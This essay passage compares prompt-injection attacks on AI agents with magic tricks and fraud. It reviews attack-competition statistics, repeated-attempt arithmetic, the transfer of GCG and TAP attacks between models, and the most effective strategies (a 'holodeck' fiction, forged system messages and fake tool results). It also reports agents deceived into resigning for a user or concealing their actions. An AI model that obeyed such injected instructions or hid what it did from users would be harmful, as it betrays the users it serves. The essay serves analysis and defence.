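The competition also shows that models do not always hide what happened from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and in about 53% of those its final answer also met the organisers' conditions, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's final answer met the conditions in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Some answers may have failed for other reasons, since certain scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. Even so, the misled agent probably often revealed something to the user, although the attackers were trying to prevent this.

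Magicians also have methods that nobody notices. Rensink and Kuhn describe experiments in which people chose which of two objects they preferred. The researchers used sleight of hand to swap the chosen object for the other, and people then explained why they liked the one they had rejected. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may similarly invent a plausible explanation for what it did. Whether a victim notices anything depends partly on what the deceiver wants.

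### One performance or a thousand attempts

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues write that a magic trick should happen once, at the pace the magician sets. A spectator who can pause, slow down or replay a trick has a much better chance of finding the method. With AI models, repetition helps the deceiver instead, because an attacker can send one message after another and the model has no memory of the earlier ones unless the software around it keeps a record.

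Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition was 0.5%, the lowest of the 13 models. With p = 0.005 and n = 1,000, the formula gives

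1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. The attacker's chances would pass 50% at the 139th attempt. A model that resists 199 attempts out of 200 would be almost certain to give way to someone with an afternoon to spare and a program to send the messages.

Measured results are lower than the values this formula gives. The table compares the two for four versions of Claude. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security. The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

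| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that p is an average over targets of very different difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker tries ten schemes, one of which works 5% of the time while the other nine never work. The average success rate is 0.5%, as in the calculation above. After 1,000 attempts with each scheme, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded with only the first, so 10% of the schemes have succeeded, not 99%.

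Something like this happened in the competition. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their attempts evenly, at about 324 per scenario, only about 7 of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attack. In fact 24 had none. Participants could choose their scenarios, so uneven effort accounts for some of the gap.

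Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better formula for jailbreaks. They give each harmful request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. After a large number N of attempts, the share of requests that still hold out is then roughly proportional to

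N^(−α),

where α is small if many requests are nearly impossible to get through. This share shrinks much more slowly than (1 − p)ⁿ. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The same rule gives a rough forecast for Opus 4.5. The share of attacks it withstood fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, which is about 0.56 times the earlier share. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, the share would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts, so about 79% of attacks would succeed. That is still a bad result for the defender, but an attacker with one particular goal might never reach it.

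Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, who learns from failures and changes the message. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. For some models they rose faster at times, which may be because people had discovered a method and reused it. Defenders can learn from failures too, and David C recommends logging an agent's failed actions because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the attack right.

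These rates don't measure a real user's chance of suffering an attack. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which few real attackers would know. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

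Fraudsters also make thousands of attempts, but a scam caller who fails usually has to phone somebody else, because the customer who hung up is now suspicious.

### Many copies of one victim

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues remark that spectators perceive things differently, and that magicians deal with this diversity every day. A fraudster faces it too, and after fooling one bank clerk, he has to start again with the next. Users of the same AI product, by contrast, may all rely on the same model with the same weights.

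In an example from OpenAI's post on its browser agent, the company's automated attacker wrote an email instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, obeyed it and resigned on the user's behalf. Anyone who had found this attack could have sent the email to any number of users, whose agents would all have had the same weakness.

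OpenAI could repair them all at once for the same reason. It trained a new version against the attacks its automated attacker had found and rolled it out to every user of the browser. According to The Decoder, the updated agent notices the email and asks the user what to do. A bank, by contrast, can send every clerk a leaflet but cannot make them all remember it by the next morning.

Identical copies of a model can behave differently because models usually choose their words with some randomness. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half succeeded against the Claude and GPT models. So an attacker who finds a weakness can expect it to work on a good share of copies, but not all.

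A repair may also fix less than it appears to. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences teach models to recognise known attacks, not to track where text comes from. If they are right, each round of training fixes the weaknesses that people have found but leaves the cause in place. The falling success rates of attacks don't show whether they are right, because a model that had memorised many attacks would also do well on a test made of similar ones.

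### Gaze, hurry and attention

Much of a magician's work is managing what people can perceive. Rensink and Kuhn describe an experiment in which spectators failed to notice a magician drop a lighter into his lap because he had drawn their attention elsewhere. Magicians also tell jokes so that people relax at the right moment.

A language model has no gaze for an attacker to direct, and it processes a whole email without being hurried. The time pressure in the persuasion experiments existed only in the text, where a stated countdown to a reboot helped to persuade the models. Zaghi-Lara and colleagues concluded from their coin tricks that speed and attention are "only an issue for humans".

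That was true of their network, which analysed every frame of the video. It is less true of current video models, some of which process only about one frame per second and would miss anything a magician did between the sampled frames.

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on the street swindle in which an operator hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. The researchers made 50 videos of this game and 50 of a similar one with cards. Each video had three objects and five swaps, and each swap took two seconds, so that a model taking one frame per second could still follow it. No performer distracted the viewer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro found the right object 34% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and every other existing model they tested was also near chance. With no swaps, most models were almost perfect, but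 a single swap made their performance drop sharply.

The models had seemed much better at this on an older test of real recordings, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%. Some of those videos used transparent or mismatched cups, so a model could find the ball without following it. When Liu and Lee kept only videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 31%.

A swindler would not need sleight of hand to fool such a model, because it fails to follow even an honest shuffle. However, when Liu and Lee trained one model to write down where each object was as the video went on, its accuracy rose above 90%. They also argue mathematically that, with five or more objects, a model of fixed size cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless it works through intermediate steps.

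Models that read text have their own limits. Schneier and Raghavan write that these models go wrong both when the context is sparse and when it is overwhelming and complex. The dull technical details that hid the countdown may have exploited the second limit. They have a similar effect to the magician's joke, but they work by giving the model more to process, not by diverting it from anything.

### Which differences matter to a defender

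People who compare attacks on AI with fraud can accept most of this and reply that they use the comparison to guide defence, not to explain how models work. In its 2026 post on designing agents, OpenAI describes social engineering as a way to think about managing risk. It recommends asking what controls a human agent would have in a similar situation and building those.

This reply is quite persuasive, because the critics end up recommending much the same thing. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that a language model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should not be able to do anything the stranger may not do. A sensible company would treat a new employee who opens letters from the public in a similar way. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never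 go away*, the rule's proponent acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

But OpenAI has not always used the comparison so modestly. On its explanatory page for the public, it describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, not just as something similar. In the same post that calls the comparison a lens, it also predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a human agent. That prediction makes sense if models fall for attacks through poor judgement, which greater intelligence ought to improve. But if they fall for attacks because they don't separate instructions from data, a more intelligent model might be just as easy to confuse.

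The evidence on this point is mixed. Models in the competition that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues put more weight on how each company trains its models. But among the Claude models in the competition, the more capable ones were more robust. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Better training could explain that result just as well as greater intelligence.

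If the comparison is only a guide to defence, a difference between models and people counts against it only when it would change what a defender does. Gaze and attention help explain why a trick works on people, but they matter little here, because an office would limit what a deceived assistant can send whether it was distracted, hurried or neither. It also matters little that a deceived model raises no alarm, because fraud victims are unaware of the deception too, and businesses already keep records for that reason.

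Hidden text does call for an extra precaution, which is either to remove text that a person could not see or to show it to the user. Asking what controls a human clerk would have does not lead to this obvious precaution, because nobody gives a clerk letters containing sentences that only she can see.

The comparison's most serious omissions are that attackers can make unlimited attempts and that AI models have identical copies, especially when the two combine. A company can train its staff to report suspicious calls, and a run of failed attempts will put them on their guard. But an attacker who wants to mislead an AI agent may be able to buy access to the same model, practise on it in private until something works, and then send the victim a single email, so the victim's company would see no failed attempts. Asking about human employees would not bring this danger to mind, because a fraudster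 cannot rehearse on an exact copy of the clerk he plans to call.

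## Whether magic tricks work on every audience

A magician, like a fraudster, can't practise on exact copies of his victims, yet he performs the same trick for audience after audience of strangers and expects it to fool nearly all of them. Rensink and Kuhn write that a method has to be strong enough to fool virtually an entire audience. They add that pickpockets manipulate their victims much as magicians do, which suggests that both exploit something general about people.

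The usual explanation for why a magic trick works on different audiences is that people share the expectations it relies on. A false toss, for example, relies on viewers expecting a throwing hand to let go of the ball. If this explanation is right, a trick should fail on viewers who lack the expectation, and psychologists have looked for such viewers among children, autistic people, birds and monkeys.

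### The false toss in a classroom and a laboratory

The first count comes from four American school classes. Triplett (1900), in *The Psychology of Conjuring Deceptions*, describes a performer who sat behind the teacher's desk, threw a tennis ball about three feet into the air and caught it, letting his hands sink low behind the desk. He threw it again, a little higher, let it drop between his legs as it fell, and raised his hands as if to throw it once more. Each child then wrote down what had happened and where the ball was when it disappeared.

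Of 165 children, 78 (47%) answered that the ball went up and disappeared. One wrote that it had gone behind a picture on the wall, and another explanation was that it was made of rubber and had burst in the air. The trick fooled 60% of the girls and 40% of the boys. Triplett offered no firm reason for the gap.

His count is rough because, as he admits, many answers were too ambiguous to show whether a child had seen a phantom ball or had only lost track of the real one. He thought the earlier throws left a trace in the eye and brain, which the empty-handed gesture then revived. But De Lucas and Duñabeitia cite later studies in which the trick worked on people who had not just watched a real throw, so a lifetime of seeing throws seems to be enough.

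Kuhn and Land made two films of the trick and showed each to 19 adults. In one, the magician's eyes and head followed the imaginary ball upwards. In the other, he looked at the hand hiding the real ball. He never threw the ball in either film, but 68% of viewers saw it rise in the first and 32% still did in the second.

These percentages represent 13 and 6 people. The paper's summary gives 63% for the illusion, which would be 12 people out of 19, and with that figure Kuhn and Land's test would narrowly miss the conventional 5% threshold for significance. The size of the gaze effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is better supported. *Magic and Misdirection* reports that later variations on the experiment strengthened the case that social cues guide viewers' attention.

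Kuhn and Land also recorded where people looked. Most viewers said they had watched the ball the whole time, but during the false toss in the first film, 11 of the 19 were looking at the magician's face and only 5 at the space above his head. When a real ball was in the air, most looked up at it. Kuhn and Land concluded that the trick had fooled people's conscious experience but not the system that controls their eye movements.

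Both 47% and 68% fall short of virtually an entire audience, partly because the researchers counted only reports of a phantom ball. One child wrote that he could not see what became of the ball, which a magician would consider a success. Live performers can also add sound. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a coin experiment in which the sound of a throw made more people see the coin rise and vanish, but did not make the illusion more convincing for people already fooled by the gesture.

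A magician can also create an expectation during the show. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* used silent films to test whether people would see an object that was never there. About a third reported seeing one, and most of them described something that fitted the objects in the films they had just watched. Tricks like this one depend less on what viewers already expect, because the performance creates part of the expectation.

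### Autistic viewers

If the magician's gaze helps the false toss, people less sensitive to social cues should fall for it less often. Kuhn, Kourkoulou and Leekam (2010), in *How Magic Changes Our Expectations About Autism*, predicted this for autistic viewers and found the opposite. According to Live Science's *Magic Trick Based on Social Cues Fools People with Autism*, 15 autistic teenagers and young adults and 16 people without autism watched a film of the trick, then marked on a still picture of the magician where they had last seen the ball. The autistic viewers were much more likely to think he had thrown it.

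Kuhn suggested to Live Science that the autistic participants' schooling might be the reason, since they all attended a special college where they would have learned to use social cues. Their eye movements suggest a different explanation. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, both groups paid similar attention to the magician's face, but the autistic viewers were slower to look there and less likely to have their eyes on the ball at the critical moment. A blog post, *Can a magician trick people with autism?* (2010), argued that they may not have been following the ball closely enough.

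The post also objected, fairly, that the study used a single six-second clip and had no version without social cues. Kuhn and Land needed two films to show that gaze mattered, so a single film cannot show that gaze misled the autistic viewers.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly, and the later studies that disagree with it used other illusions. The 2025 study *Intact Susceptibility to Visual Illusions in Autistic Individuals* tested three size illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among big ones. Autistic and non-autistic people were equally susceptible, which the researchers took as a sign that autistic people do use prior expectations. Older results conflict. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* describes work by Ropar and Mitchell in which autistic children were as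 susceptible as others to two illusions, resisted a third and were unusually susceptible to a fourth.

A drawing of circles has no performer whose gaze viewers could follow, so these results provide little evidence about tricks that use gaze. The review *Social cognitive impairment and autism* is more relevant. It reports that many autistic people can follow someone's gaze, especially when asked to, but often do not do so spontaneously. It also groups the false-toss result with other signs that autistic people allocate attention differently.

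The study shows that the trick can work on autistic people, though it is too small to show that they are easier to fool than other people. The result is a problem for the theory of shared expectations, because researchers had predicted that autistic people would be harder to fool.

### Children, repeat viewers and people who know the secret

Younger children seem to be more easily misled by repetition, which a magician uses when he makes two real throws before the false one. Triplett reports an experiment by the psychologists Binet and Henri, who showed children a line and asked them to find its match on a card of lines, then repeated the task with a card that had no match. Of the children aged 7 to 9, 88% picked a line anyway, compared with 60% of those aged 9 to 11 and 47% of those aged 11 to 13. But age may not be much protection, since Triplett judged from another researcher's experiments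 that university students were no harder to dupe than schoolchildren.

Children can also be fooled without finding anything impossible. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a study in which younger children were more likely to believe that an object had really vanished, or to give a supernatural cause, while older ones proposed increasingly plausible methods. A vanish seems impossible only to a viewer who believes that objects go on existing when they are out of sight. Rensink and Kuhn describe experiments in which developmental psychologists test babies for this belief by covering an object with a screen, then removing the screen to show that the object has gone. The psychologists assume that a baby who expects objects to persist will be surprised.

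Adults who know too much are a different problem for a magician, which is one reason to perform a trick only once. In *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020) measured how much repetition helps viewers work out a trick. They recruited people through the University of Bergen's Facebook page, and 75 finished the experiment. Each person watched films of nine tricks, seeing each trick three times, and explained after every showing how they thought the magician had done it. The researchers discarded answers about tricks the viewer already knew.

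The tricks were of three types:

- In the first, viewers take the space behind something to be empty when it is not. A cigarette seems to vanish from the magician's hand, but it is behind his middle finger.
- In the second, viewers take partly covered pieces to be one continuous object. The magician seems to cut the ends off a rope, leaving a closed loop, and then to put them back. In fact he has one long rope and one short one.
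- The third type depends on where viewers direct their attention or on what they assume. The lighter that falls unnoticed into the magician's lap is an example.

Viewers solved the third type far more often than the other two, and a second showing helped them much more with it. The hidden-object tricks remained very hard to explain after three showings, and even viewers who had worked out the secrets still rated these tricks as highly magical. One possible reason is that the illusion persists when people know the secret. Svalebjørg and colleagues had expected those ratings to drop, though less than for the attention tricks, but they did not drop. They suggest that discovering a secret may itself feel like seeing something impossible, so the ratings don't cleanly measure whether the illusion survived.

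De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that, for tricks that rely on attention, viewers who knew the method beforehand were significantly more likely to notice the secret action. But a false explanation can make the secret harder to find than no explanation at all. In another study they describe, people heard one false and unlikely explanation of a card trick. The cards were actually all identical, but 80% of participants failed to work this out even when the researchers invited them to look for an alternative.

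### Jays and monkeys

Animals are a harder test because they have never seen a magic show and many have no hands. Eurasian jays, members of the crow family, are a natural choice because they hide food to eat later. The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds*, written by the researchers, explains that a bird in this family may pretend to hide food in many places so that a watching thief cannot tell where the food is.

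Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*, showed three sleight-of-hand tricks to six jays and 80 people. The magician used a worm, and the jays had learned to peck the fist that held it. ScienceAlert summarises the results.

| Sleight | What the magician does | People | Jays |
|---|---|---|---|
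| Palm transfer | Pretends to pass the worm to the other hand but keeps it in the palm | Largely fooled | Not fooled |
| French drop | Pretends to take the worm from one hand with the other, while it drops into the first palm | Largely fooled | Not fooled |
| Fast pass | Moves the worm from hand to hand very quickly | Largely fooled | Fooled |

The researchers concluded that the palm transfer and the French drop rely on what people expect of hands that handle objects, and that jays lack those expectations. The 2026 review *Development of cognition in corvids* notes that even birds that people have long fed by hand lack the expectations that the French drop relies on.

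The jays could have beaten the tricks without understanding them. A bird that always pecks the fist where it last saw the worm would get both false transfers right, and a transfer too quick to see would fool it, which matches the results in the table. The study also tested only six birds, which may not represent jays in general, let alone other birds.

In *Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability* (2023), Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues performed the French drop for animals that do have hands, three species of New World monkey. To fall for the trick, a viewer has to see one hand reach over, partly hidden, and assume that its thumb and fingers have gripped the object. According to Kowatek's web report *Monkeys with human-like hands can be fooled by sleight-of-hand magic* (2023), the three species differ in their ability to make this grip. Capuchins can bring the thumb precisely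 against the fingers. Squirrel monkeys have opposable thumbs but cannot use them for an accurate grip. Marmosets have no opposable thumbs, and their hands are suited to climbing thick tree trunks.

Scimex's *Monkey magic* reports that the trick fooled only the monkeys with opposable thumbs, so it failed on the marmosets. The University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs* concludes that an animal may need to share a physical ability to anticipate correctly how others will use it. The trick also worked on squirrel monkeys, so a rough version of the ability seems to be enough. Viewers don't need the magician's skill, because a person who has never palmed a coin still knows what taking one looks like.

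This result supports the theory of shared expectations better than the jay study does, because anyone can examine a monkey's thumbs without showing the monkey a trick, so the explanation does not depend on the outcome it is meant to explain. But the study covers only three species, and they differ in more than their thumbs. Capuchins also make and use tools, as Longo (2023) notes in a commentary on the study.

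The marmosets resisted the French drop because they could not predict a grip, so they did not make the wrong prediction that the trick requires. A better understanding of hands therefore makes a viewer easier to fool. The coin-tracking network that Zaghi-Lara and colleagues tested also resisted the grasping trick because it could not predict a grip.

### How far to trust the studies

De Lucas and Duñabeitia found 55 studies of magic and human cognition published between 1995 and 2026. The median study had 50 participants, and many studies included no formal calculation of the sample size they needed. Most came from Britain (22) and the United States (8) and tested adults at universities. Japan produced four, and Taiwan and Colombia one each. Hardly any research has therefore directly tested whether tricks work equally well on people from different cultures, which De Lucas and Duñabeitia list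 among the priorities for future research.

They rated 14 of the studies as relatively strong, 34 as raising moderate concerns and 7 as raising substantial ones. Different laboratories agree most about attention and misdirection, but the 17 studies on that topic include 5 of the 7 weakest. Agreement among laboratories partly makes up for the weakness of individual studies, but less so if the laboratories share the same habits. Most of the attention studies showed their tricks on film, which ensures that every viewer sees the same performance. But a filmed performer, unlike a live one, can't wait for a laugh or change the trick when he sees someone watching the wrong hand.

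The tricks that get studied are probably also a biased sample. Researchers choose famous tricks, and a trick becomes famous by working on the audiences that magicians usually play to. Magicians would have dropped tricks that regularly fail before psychologists could study them.

### Which tricks travel furthest

Among people, hidden-object tricks seem to work on the widest range of audiences. They still work when repeated, and *The Other Side of Magic*, a theoretical paper on how people perceive hidden things, calls many of their elements essentially self-working because they rely on automatic processes rather than the performer's skill. They may also work without vision. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a study of three tricks with flexible materials, including one in which the magician appears to cut a rope in half. People found a version they could follow without seeing it about as magical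 as the original.

Social cues are less dependable, even without a change of audience. The magician's gaze helps the false toss, but Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, found that it does not help the French drop, though magicians have long held that it does. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report a coin trick that was less convincing when viewers could see the magician's face, and a version of three-card monte in which the magician's patter did not reliably affect whether people noticed a mark on a card.

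Svalebjørg and colleagues, however, compared hidden-object tricks with tricks of attention and reasoning, not with gaze, and their viewers could all read a Norwegian survey. A trick that keeps working through three showings to the same person may not work in another country, though it seems reasonable to expect that it will if the process behind it really is automatic. Speed is the only method in these studies that fooled birds as well as people, but it did not fool the coin-tracking network.

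Magicians' experience supports the claim that tricks transfer across audiences only in the weak sense that a trick made for one audience will fool many people in another. The false toss did so with American schoolchildren in 1900, British adults a century later and a small group of autistic students. The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that a trick will fool about the same share of each audience, since changing where the magician looked was enough to halve the share within a single experiment. Neither claim covers viewers who lack the expectation that a trick relies on. To predict whether a new audience will be fooled, a researcher has to find out what it expects without using the trick itself, as one can by examining a monkey's thumb. Nobody has done this for most human audiences.

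## Whether an attack on one AI model works on others

The comparison with magic tricks suggests that a semantic exploit that fools one model should fool others, because it works through meaning and every capable model responds to meaning. There is no obvious reason for a string of gibberish that a computer has fitted to one model's weights to work on another. Researchers can check this prediction by sending the same text to another model and counting the successes, which is easier than gathering a new audience for a magic trick.

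The prediction is about half right. Gibberish attacks developed on a small model usually fail on other companies' leading models, though they have sometimes transferred well. Most semantic exploits that fool weak models also usually fail on those leading models.

### Two ways of attacking the same agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares the two kinds of attack on AI agents. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles office files and email, bank payments, travel bookings or messages on the chat service Slack. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as finding out who is coming to an event, but the material it reads contains an attacker's instruction, such as to email a stranger. A program then checks whether the agent sent the email. In each workplace, the researchers paired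 each of five ordinary tasks with each of four attacker's goals, for a total of 80 pairs.

For token-level search, they adapted GCG, a jailbreaking method that other researchers had introduced in 2023. The adapted version places the attacker's plain-language instruction between two strings of 15 tokens. It repeatedly swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses the model's weights to choose which swaps to try, so it needs white-box access. The strings it produces are mostly gibberish, though one contained a garbled promise to send the attacker's email.

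In TAP, the meaning-based method, GPT-5 drafted messages, a smaller model scored how willing the agent seemed to go along with each one, and GPT-5 revised the best. TAP needs only the agent's replies. It took about 0.6 hours to produce a message for one task, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

The main target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights from Alibaba. When each method had to produce one message that would work on many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Messages made for a single task did about as well, at 44.6% and 23.0%. A plain order, with no search, worked in about 25% of the Slack tests and 20% of the banking tests but almost never in the other two workplaces, for roughly 11% overall.

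TAP succeeded against GPT-5 only 4.7% of the time, although at least one of four separate attempts worked on 30% of the task pairs. The researchers could not run GCG on GPT-5 because OpenAI does not publish its weights, so they tried strings made on small open models. Those strings worked less than 1% of the time.

TAP attacked GPT-5 directly and revised its messages in response to GPT-5's replies, so the two GPT-5 figures don't show that meaningful messages transfer between models while gibberish doesn't. Hofer and colleagues did not test whether the messages that fooled Qwen3-4B would also have fooled GPT-5.

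### How well the strings transferred

They did measure transfer for the GCG strings. They took strings that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 of the task pairs. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where the strings were made | 61.3% | 47.5% |
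| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in design and training hinder transfer more than differences in size. The strings kept a good part of their success on a Qwen model nearly 60 times as large as the one they came from, but lost almost all of it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Strings made for many tasks transferred better than strings made for one. On Qwen3-32B, the many-task strings kept about 76% of their original success rate, compared with 40% for the single-task strings.

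The strings may have contributed little to some of the successes within the Qwen family. Each pair of strings surrounds a readable instruction, and a plain order without strings worked on a fair number of the Slack and banking tasks, at least on the smallest model.

### Different messages for weak and strong models

The semantic exploits that worked on Qwen3-4B were crude. A general-purpose message written as an urgent order from an administrator often worked on the first attempt. It was about as effective on travel tasks, which the researchers had excluded from the search, as on the tasks it was made for.

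GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders and carry on with the user's task. The messages that worked on it looked like they belonged in the document. One presented the attacker's bank details as the payment instructions on a bill that the user had asked the agent to read. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but still used the details in its work. Another message described deleting a file as a step the calendar software required before the agent could add the user's event. GPT-5 resisted many other attacks by asking the user a question instead of acting. The messages made for it generalised less well, and none worked on the travel tasks.

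OpenAI described this pattern from its own experience, with blunt commands failing as models improve and plausible stories replacing them. The prediction therefore needs a qualification, because a fake order from an administrator mostly doesn't work on the better model, even though it is as much a semantic exploit as a fake bill. Both rely on a false role or context.

Hofer and colleagues list several limits of their study. All the transferred strings came from one small model, and strings fitted to several models at once might transfer better. They tested 80 of AgentDojo's more than 900 task pairs to keep the cost down. The token-level search may also have been weak. In a side test, random token swaps worked about 33% of the time, slightly more often than swaps guided by the model's weights (25%), so the guidance was not helping. They note that an October 2025 study of adaptive attacks also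 found gradient-based search the least effective method on AgentDojo.

The meaning-based search was also limited by the models it used. When the scoring model predicted that a message would succeed against Qwen3-4B, it was right only 52.3% of the time. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model the researchers tried as the writer, sometimes refused to write an attack or wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Its all-purpose messages succeeded 10.7% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for GPT-5's, and 0.4% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 4.7%. Meaning-based attacks may therefore improve with the models that write them.

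Automated search can also produce additions that transfer to leading models. Hofer and colleagues describe a method by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr that trains a model by trial and error to write short additions to an injected instruction. These additions often succeeded against several leading models. The failure of GCG strings on GPT-5 is therefore good evidence about GCG but weaker evidence about machine-made text in general.

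### Rerunning the attacks from a competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran the test missing from Hofer and colleagues' experiment. After their public competition, they sent 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, to all 13 models from the competition and to two others.

Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 51% and 53% on the two weakest models, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Sixteen percent worked on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

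How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. The organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that did not transfer to any closed model.

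People wrote these attacks, and nearly all of them are readable instructions and stories. Those developed against a weak model did no better on Claude than the GCG strings developed against Qwen3-4B. The tests are not directly comparable, since the competition also required the agent to hide what it had done, but readable attacks, like gibberish ones, can clearly fail to transfer to stronger models.

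The simplest explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. An attack strong enough for the most resistant model will usually be strong enough for the rest, while an attack that beat a weak model may have been only just strong enough. The 44 attacks did not always work on other models, though this explanation might lead one to expect that they would. Chance is part of the reason, since many attacks failed even when the organisers reran them on the model they had beaten.

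Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But those attacks may instead have come from scenarios that are easy to attack. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only a minority of scenarios, and every model may do badly in those. The transfer rates would then partly measure how easy the scenarios are. Comparing attacks developed against different models within a single scenario would separate the two explanations.

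Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which the organisers say may have inflated transfer. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

### One fiction in 21 scenarios

The attack that worked in the most scenarios falsely told the agent that it was inside a simulated environment, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and gave it a fake control panel with instructions to follow. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions, which were nearly identical and worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 models. The next most widespread template, which imitated a formal document announcing new rules, succeeded in 8 scenarios and on 5 models.

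The holodeck story worked in 21 scenarios in the sense that some version of it succeeded at least once in each, which is easy to achieve with thousands of attempts. Fictional framings of all kinds succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% across the whole competition. So the holodeck story was more adaptable than reliable. Still, an attacker who needs only one success may prefer a template that takes almost no rewriting.

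### Forged formats

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by strategy. A language model tagged each submission, software grouped the tags, and the researchers checked the final list of 27 strategies, which fall roughly into three groups. The averages in the table are weighted by how many attempts used each strategy.

| Kind of strategy | Examples | Number | Range of success rates | Average |
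|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persuasion and false stories | Rewards and threats, invented authority, urgency, fake endorsements, emotional appeals | 10 | 1.6–4.0% | 3.3% |
| Forged message format | Fake reasoning, fake system messages, fake earlier turns, fake tool results | 6 | 3.6–4.3% | 3.8% |
| Other | Fiction, repetition, hidden or encoded text, orders to act silently, orders not to think critically | 11 | 1.9–4.1% | 3.3% |

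Some strategies could go in a different row. For example, Dziemian and colleagues describe telling an agent to stop thinking critically as social engineering. The differences between the averages are small, partly because a typical attempt used four strategies at once, so each success counts toward several of them. But all six forged formats did well, and the least successful of them did better than eight of the ten persuasion strategies. Emotional appeals did worst of all 27 strategies, though participants used them in only about 1,150 attempts.

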